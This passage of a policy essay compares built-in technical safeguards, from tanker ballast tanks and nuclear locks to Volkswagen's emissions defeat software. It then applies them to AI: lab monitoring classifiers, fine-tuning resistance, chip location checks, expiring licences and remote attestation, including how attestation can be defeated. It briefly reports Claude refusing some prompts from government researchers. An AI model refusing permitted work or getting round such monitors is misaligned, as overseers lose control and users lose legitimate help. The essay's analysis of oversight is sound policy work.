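| | The US National Academy of Sciences assumed that 50 percent of tankers were breaking the limit in 1981, and 15 to 20 percent in 1989 |
| **Equipment on tankers built before 1980** | 94 percent had one of the two systems |
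| **Equipment on tankers built from 1980 to 1982** | 98 percent had segregated tanks |
| **Equipment on tankers built after 1982** | 98 percent had both systems |

The evidence on discharges is weaker than the evidence on equipment. The surveys stopped before the discharge limit took effect, and the Academy's later figures are assumptions. But independent owners admitted that tankers often broke the limit, and oil slicks and dead seabirds also suggested that they did. The equipment figures come from a register of large tankers in service at the end of 1991, so they leave out any ship that sailed without the equipment and was scrapped before then.

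Some owners would have installed crude oil washing anyway, since it saved them about $9,000 per voyage. When owners of older tankers could choose, 89 percent of the ships got crude oil washing and only 36 percent got segregated tanks. The segregated tanks are the better test of the rule because they earned owners nothing. An American threat to require the tanks unilaterally doesn't explain them either, since the United States bought less than 20 percent of the world's oil imports and owners could have limited the tanks to ships that served American ports.

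### Why owners didn't cheat

A tanker that makes ten trips a year for 30 years has 300 chances to break the discharge limit, but its owner decides only once whether to install the tanks. Pilots who spotted an oil slick often couldn't tell which ship had left it. Inspectors in the ports where tankers loaded could have treated suspiciously clean cargo tanks as proof of a violation, but oil-exporting countries had little interest in checking, and a port that did so risked losing business to its neighbours. Inspectors in any port could see that equipment was missing, for as long as the ship sailed.

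Punishment for discharges was also weak. If a violation happened on the high seas, the case went to the country where the owner had registered the ship, and that country earned fees from shipowners. Between 1983 and 1990, port and coastal states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected, and the average fine was never more than $7,000. The expected fine was therefore at most about $2,300 for a captain who was certain to be detected, and at most about $230 for one who had a one-in-ten chance of being detected.

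A tanker without the right equipment could hardly do business. Classification societies, the private organisations that check ships against technical standards, could refuse to certify it, and insurers wouldn't cover an uncertified ship. Ports could also detain it, which cost the owner several thousand dollars a day, and refitting the ship could cost millions.

Few countries ever detained a ship for this. Mitchell argues that if owners had complied mainly because they feared punishment, some would first have broken the rule to find out which ports enforced it. That didn't happen. He thinks most owners concluded they could never get a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer all to go along with a violation. If each had a 20 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all three would agree would be less than 1 percent.

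Owners who paid for segregated tanks could also see that all their competitors were paying for them, which is what a player in an assurance game needs to know. Under the discharge limit, owners who complied had to assume that others were saving money by breaking it.

Governments found the rule easier to accept because most of its cost was years away. The 1973 version applied only to large tankers built from 1980 on. Many shipping countries also voted for it to avoid an American proposal that would have cost them more.

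### Equipment that crews can bypass

Segregated tanks need little from the crew, but the treaty (reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium) still had to forbid ballast water in the cargo tanks except in severe weather. Other pollution equipment works only if someone runs and maintains it. A 2009 bulletin by the Standard Club, a ship insurer, lists poor maintenance, a lack of spare parts and weak supervision among the common causes of MARPOL violations. It also mentions crew members who cut corners because they thought it helped the company. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million because engineers had used a "magic pipe" to bypass a ship's treatment equipment and send oily waste into the sea. The authorities found out because a newly hired engineer reported it.

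The private inspectors, known as classification societies, can also be a weak point, because shipowners pay them and can switch to a more lenient one. By 1992, the industry no longer universally trusted the societies to certify only safe and seaworthy ships (Maritime Reporter, 1992). Inspectors would find it harder to excuse a whole set of missing tanks than a corroded plate, which may be why this problem weakened the equipment rule so little.

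### Nuclear weapons and the missing code

Around 1960, American inspectors visited an airfield in Europe where an allied pilot sat in a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without permission, and one of the inspectors told him to shoot the bomb instead.

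In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to install permissive action links, which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) describes as cryptographic combination locks on nuclear weapons. He says they were originally meant to stop America's allies from using the weapons without permission. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, adds that officials feared Soviet-bloc troops might overrun a base before anyone could move or use the weapons.

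The people who guard or carry the weapon receive the code only with an authorised order, so an ally or a thief who has the weapon can't set it off. Later versions of the lock take codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. With six digits and ten guesses, a guesser would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding the code. Bypassing the lock would make more sense, so designers buried it deep inside the weapon and arranged for tampering to ruin the weapon. How well this works is secret, so outsiders have to rely on what the designers say.

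Senior generals resisted the locks, partly because they took the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted them. They eventually accepted that the locks also gave them more freedom, since they could spread weapons over many bases in a crisis without losing control of them. But installation was slow. During a confrontation between Greece and Turkey in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no locks.

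A lock doesn't restrain people who choose its code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's account confuses permissive action links with a separate control system on the missiles. If Blair was right about the zeros, though, the military had complied with the order to install a lock but left it effectively unlocked.

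### Web certificates that browsers reject

The owner of a nuclear arsenal can install a lock on every weapon in it. No single owner controls the web, but a few companies enforced a disclosure rule across most of it.

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and most of them can issue one for any website, so one careless authority can endanger every site. In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, Stark, Sleevi and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

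Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. It works in three steps:

1. The authority sends each certificate to public logs. Anyone can read a log, and its mathematical structure lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or altered an entry.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to list the certificate.
3. The browser looks for the timestamps and rejects a certificate that doesn't have them.

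Website owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. Google's Chrome browser requires timestamps from logs run by at least two different organisations, so an attacker would have to corrupt more than one of them to hide a certificate.

Chrome won't accept a certificate that the issuing authority has hidden, so an authority that hides one has sold its customer a certificate that doesn't work in Chrome. The rule therefore doesn't need a regulator to find and fine authorities that fail to disclose. After Enron, by contrast, companies that hid waivers of their ethics codes usually suffered no penalty.

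Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how the company phased in the requirement. From January 2015, Chrome stopped showing the special status of certain premium certificates if they weren't in a log, though the websites still worked. From June 2016, it rejected new unlogged certificates from Symantec, which had issued some certificates improperly. From 30 April 2018, the requirement covered all new public certificates. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* shows that the company had postponed this last step by six months.

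By 2018 more than 60 percent of encrypted web traffic supported Certificate Transparency, and Stark and colleagues found that it rarely caused errors. They credit its gradual introduction and the fairly small number of certificate authorities, which could do the work for millions of websites. Google says that virtually all public authorities now log their certificates by default. Böck (2018) reports in *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory* that the logs had helped to uncover many mistakes by authorities before the requirement became general.

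The system relies on a gatekeeper that people can't easily avoid. Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, think it might have failed if only smaller companies had supported it. Other browsers were slow to follow, and Firefox began to enforce it only in 2025. When Chrome did show a warning, some users clicked past it or switched to another browser. If most people had done that, authorities would have had little reason to comply. The system also gives Google a lot of power, because Google makes the browser, runs some of the logs and sets the policy.

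### When Apple said it couldn't comply

In 2014 Apple began encrypting most of the data on an iPhone with a key that depends on the owner's passcode and a secret number inside the phone's chip. Apple keeps no copy of this key. Police with a warrant used to be able to get data from a locked phone through Apple, but Apple now said it couldn't help. If Apple had merely promised not to open phones, a court could have ordered it to break the promise.

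In February 2016 the FBI tried another approach. It wanted to open the phone of a man who had helped to kill 14 people in San Bernardino, California, so a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. These limits mattered more than the encryption. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in 13 minutes. But if the phone erases its data after ten wrong guesses, the chance of finding the passcode in time is one in a thousand.

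Apple argued that the court had no power to make it write the software, and that doing so would endanger its other customers. It didn't claim that it was unable to write it. The phone would accept any update with Apple's digital signature, so in that sense the company still held a key. The FBI withdrew the case in March, after someone else found a way into the phone, and the courts never settled whether they could force Apple to write the software.

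Governments can also keep people from using a built-in protection without breaking it. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that Apple itself couldn't read. Apple then stopped offering this encryption to new customers in Britain.

Police forces object that a company shouldn't be able to redesign its product so that courts can't obtain evidence. This is a fair concern about any strong technical lock, because a design that prevents a company from giving in to pressure also prevents it from complying with a legitimate order.

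### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen also built technology into its products, but the company kept control of that technology. From 2009 to 2015 it sold diesel cars in the United States with equipment that could keep nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, within the legal limit. Official emissions tests took place on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds, so the software that ran the equipment could recognise them from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. On the road, the software reduced the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

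An inspector who only checked whether the equipment was there would have found nothing wrong. Volkswagen controlled the device and, in effect, the test, because carmakers ran most of the official tests themselves and regulators used the same procedure when they repeated some of them.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem in 2014 by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. After more than a year of questions, American regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. The threat of not being able to sell its new cars led it to admit in September 2015 what it had done. The scandal has cost it more than $30 billion.

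### Four conditions

The cases differ in who holds the key, who can inspect the technology, whether a gatekeeper can refuse a product without it, and whether removing it is slow and visible:

| | Who holds the key? | Can outsiders inspect it? | Can a gatekeeper refuse? | Is removal slow and visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Segregated ballast tanks** | Nobody needs one | Yes, in any port | Classification societies, insurers and ports | Yes, it takes a shipyard |
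| **Permissive action links** | Commanders away from the weapon | No, the designs are secret | No | Tampering ruins the weapon |
| **Certificate Transparency** | Log operators sign the timestamps | Yes, anyone can read the logs | Browsers | Not for browser makers, who can change their policy with an update |
| **iPhone encryption** | The owner has the passcode, and Apple signs updates | Partly | No | Apple could weaken it with an update |
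| **Volkswagen's emission controls** | Volkswagen | Road tests could, but official tests didn't | Regulators, once they had evidence | No, the software did it automatically |

A built-in limit doesn't need all four. Segregated tanks have no key, and nobody outside the government can inspect a permissive action link. But in each success, the party with a reason to break the limit couldn't do so alone and in secret, the way Volkswagen could for six years.

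Inspection and refusal seem to work best together, much as detection and punishment do in treaties. The road tests alone didn't make Volkswagen confess, but regulators couldn't have justified refusing its cars without them. Whoever has the power to refuse also needs a reason to use it. An insurer has one because it may have to pay for the damage if it covers a badly equipped ship, while a port that turns the ship away just loses a customer.

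The last condition has a drawback, because a built-in limit that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. Mitchell notes that the discharge limit was the cheaper and more flexible rule, and that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth. Shipowners who had installed the tanks were stuck with them for decades. AI changes so fast that a built-in limit could be out of date within a year.

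For some problems, there is also no technology to install. Mitchell gives the example of wildlife protection, which governments can rarely achieve with equipment. Deciding whether to delay an AI release because of a worrying test result is probably another such problem.

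## Could technology stop a lab from dropping a safeguard?

A lab can build a safeguard into the service that hosts a model, the model itself, or the chips that train and run it. Any of these can restrain the model's users, but restraining the lab is much harder because it writes the software, trains the model and usually has exclusive use of the chips. A dispute over military AI in February 2026 shows the difference.

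### Limits that existed only in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used a special version named Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed some work that Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

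The court called these prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplied the model, and the department or its contractors ran it. Anthropic couldn't read their prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of finding out whether the department had broken the terms.

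In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

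Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In the two-lab example, a lab does worst when it keeps a safeguard that the other drops, and Hegseth was in effect telling Anthropic that it was in that position.

### What OpenAI kept under its own control

OpenAI made a deal with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce because it hosts the model and runs classifiers, which are programs that check how people use it.

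| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted uses** | Those in a usage policy with two firm prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with some limits tied to law and department policy |
| **Where the model runs** | On systems that Anthropic can't reach | Only in the cloud, never on a device in the field |
| **Monitoring** | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
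| **The lab's staff** | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved |

The government didn't dispute the facts about Claude Gov in court. The other column comes from OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI published only the parts of the contract it considered relevant.

Those parts are narrower than the red lines. For example, the contract forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies. Because the ban covers only "deliberate" tracking, a dispute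 could depend on what an official intended. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

### Could hosting hold where a contract would not?

Hosting helps prevent some uses. If OpenAI never hands over the model, the department can't load it onto a drone that flies without a connection. But a weapon with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, so OpenAI seems too confident when it says that fully autonomous weapons would require the model to run on the device.

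Surveillance is harder to block because a classifier receives a request but not its purpose. A search for patterns in a million location records may look the same whether the people tracked are suspects abroad or protesters in Ohio.

Classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose the department sends a million requests a day, and 100 of them serve a prohibited purpose. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will produce about 1,090 flags, of which about one in twelve is correct. OpenAI's cleared staff would have to investigate every flag and would need the department's help to learn what each request was for.

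Cost is less of a reason to drop a safeguard than it used to be. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical and other weapons, cut the success rate of attempts to trick a model from 86 to 4.4 percent in an automated test. They also added almost 24 percent to the cost of computing the answers. In January 2026 the company described a new version that adds about 1 percent. A lab gains little by dropping a safeguard that cheap, unless the safeguard is driving away an important customer.

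The defence department was such a customer, and it had just shown how much pressure it was willing to use. OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion" over its safety measures, which means that OpenAI can switch them off but the department can't. Apple could truthfully tell the police that it had no key to a customer's iPhone, but OpenAI can't tell the department that it is unable to remove its classifiers. An official who wants them gone can therefore put pressure on the company without having to defeat the technology.

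In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost the contract to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. To tell whether he was right, outsiders would need to know how often the classifiers have stopped a request and whether OpenAI has ever loosened them after a complaint.

### When a refusal counts as a security risk

The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude during a military operation. The court also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, a senior official had emailed Amodei "we are very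 close here" about a new contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", while the law behind the first concerns adversaries. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the department's operations, even if the company couldn't change the model afterwards.

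According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. It held that the department didn't have to show malice. The California order describes what seems to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority also counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to send software updates as evidence.

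The department refused a product partly because it had safeguards, whereas insurers and ports could refuse an oil tanker for lacking pollution equipment. The department also accepted the kind of continuing control by OpenAI that it had wrongly accused Anthropic of having, which makes it hard to believe that control was the main objection. The appeals court found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its advocacy.

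Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant one. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but the California ruling still blocks the wider ban.

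### Safeguards inside the model

Every leading lab already trains its models to refuse some requests, which costs little compared with the rest of training. This restrains users imperfectly and hardly restrains the lab, which has the model's weights and can train another version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's assurance that it isn't giving the department a "guardrails off" model implies that it could make one.

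Refusals are weaker still once a lab publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing. People have done this repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, points out that developers can't recall a model after releasing its weights.

Filtering the training data is a deeper safeguard, because a model never trained on a dangerous subject has no knowledge of it for a user to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with text related to biological threats removed. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier protections, added after the main training,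 had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

The filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1 percent, and the models did just as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. It is also uncertain how well the method would work on frontier models, which are far larger and may be able to reconstruct missing knowledge from related science.

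Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training, so that developers can delete that part afterwards. Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology knowledge in a small model trained on Wikipedia, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by a standard unlearning method.

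We can't learn much from either result about what would stop a lab. These methods make a safeguard expensive to undo for a person with a few rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 300 million tokens in their test, less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training. A frontier lab could afford far more retraining, and it would still have the unfiltered data.

A model-level safeguard can constrain the lab if someone else decides which version goes into use. The defence department has this kind of power over Claude Gov. Anthropic can't modify a model once it is running on the department's systems, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. A regulator could have a similar power over the models a lab offers to the public. It would approve a version, record its digital fingerprint (a short number calculated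 from the weights, which changes if the weights do), and check that the lab was still serving that version. The regulator would probably need evidence from the chips running the model to check this without trusting the lab.

### Finding out where a chip is

The simplest proposal for chips is a location check. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

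200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres away.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds. Forwarding the message through another computer only adds delay, which makes the chip look further away. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. But a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since the network may be busy, and a disconnected chip won't reply at all.

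### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, could soon make location checks common. It is meant to stop companies from smuggling American AI chips to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December it got the last approval it needed to join the annual defence bill. Congress hasn't passed the defence bill yet, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

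The Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, but the mechanism wouldn't have to be the check described above. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted periodic audits, or certificates from American companies that controlled the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, finds much the same choice in the March version and objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a predictable audit. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

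The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

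On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says this could address some of the lawmakers' concerns, although the Act might still create new costs for the company. Nvidia's decision suggests that tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would work against a determined smuggler.

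Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say that signal-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim seems fair for a check that reveals only a chip's rough position. They also argue that the government could safely allow more exports if it knew where the chips were.

The Act would place almost no limits on an American lab. It covers chips that leave the country, and it lets officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. A lab that trained its models in Texas could drop all its safeguards without breaking this law.

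### Licences that run out

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Researchers have proposed similar systems in which the licence expires. One could work like this:

1. The chipmaker stores the licensing authority's public key in each chip, which lets the chip recognise the authority's signature. It also adds a counter that the owner can't reset.
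2. The chip produces a request containing its serial number and a new random number.
3. The authority checks that the lab is meeting its conditions, such as keeping a particular safeguard. It then signs a licence for that chip and that request, so the lab can't copy the licence to another chip or use it twice.
4. The chip checks the signature and starts work, while its counter tracks how much of the licence it has used.
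5. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one.

The lab could carry requests and licences in and out on a memory stick, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can respond to a breach. An H100 at full speed performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so a lab with 100,000 of them needs over 16 weeks for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. With one-week licences, the authority could halt the run within a week of learning that the lab had dropped a safeguard. With 90-day licences, the lab could complete more than three-quarters of the run before its licences expired. But with short licences, a fault at the authority would stop every lab within days.

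This mechanism is less ready than location checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which three include offline licensing and four include some kind of kill switch. No government requires either for AI chips, and many existing chips lack the necessary security. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later.

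### Proving what a chip has run

A licence controls how much a chip computes but not what it computes. Outsiders can check which software a chip loads through remote attestation. A secure module in the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the chip's secret key, and the outsider compares the signed fingerprint with an approved one. A regulator could use this to confirm, without seeing anyone's prompts, that OpenAI's classifiers were running. Nvidia's newer data-centre chips already offer a basic form of remote attestation, mainly to reassure customers who process confidential data on rented computers.

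Those customers usually worry about hackers or a careless cloud company, but a regulator would have to worry about the lab that runs the servers. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat several of the leading attestation systems. A lab that wanted to fake its attestations would have that access, as well as excellent engineers and plenty of time.

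Inspections would make tampering riskier if tampering left visible marks. If a lab tampered with 1 percent of its chips, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one tampered chip. A software flaw would be worse, because the lab might exploit it on every chip without opening any. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, so a regulator would still have to count chips and look for hidden ones.

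A chipmaker could limit the training of large models without keys or signatures by building chips that communicate quickly with a few neighbours and slowly with all others. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer users' questions. Five of the eight proposals include such restrictions. A lab would have to replace or rebuild its chips to escape the limit. But the limit would also obstruct training that nobody objects to, and new training methods that need less communication could make it useless.

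### Who should hold the other key?

A lab can remove any safeguard that it controls alone, however sophisticated the technology. The safeguard binds the lab only if somebody else holds part of the control and is willing to say no. Each candidate also has reasons to say yes:

| Who holds part of the control | What it could withhold | Why it might give in, or misuse its power |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | A licence, or approval of a new model | Politicians may press it to help a favoured lab or punish a critic |
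| **Chipmaker** | Firmware updates and new chips | The lab is one of its best customers |
| **Cloud provider** | Computing power | It may own part of the lab, as Amazon and Google do of Anthropic and Microsoft does of OpenAI |
| **Rival lab** | Its signature on a change | It gains by blocking even sensible changes, or the two labs may trade favours |

The Pentagon dispute gives a real-world reason to worry about the risk in the first row. If the California court is right, the government used a security law to punish Anthropic for criticising it. If the same officials had controlled chip licences, they could have shut the company down or made a licence conditional on removing the two prohibitions it wanted to keep.

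Foreign customers have the same fear about the United States. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips. Nvidia replied in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, arguing that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile states. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, but its security argument is sound. Someone who stole the licensing authority's key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker able to block new licences could shut down data centres around the world.

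Splitting the key would reduce these risks. Suppose three bodies, such as a regulator, a cloud provider and an outside evaluator, vote on each request to loosen a safeguard. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous change and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a harmless one. If they err independently, the results depend on how many signatures the lab needs:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a dangerous change goes through | Chance that a harmless change fails |
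|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Three signatures might offer little more protection than one if the three bodies shared the same interests, for example if the government could pressure all of them or if they all owned shares in the lab.

The lock should let a lab add a safeguard immediately, for instance to block a new kind of cyberattack, and require other signatures only to remove one. If a safeguard malfunctions, such as a classifier that suddenly blocks doctors' questions about poisons, the system could let the lab suspend it for 24 hours without other signatures, as long as the module sent a signed notice to the other key holders. A lab could abuse that exception, but it couldn't do so in secret unless it had also broken the module.
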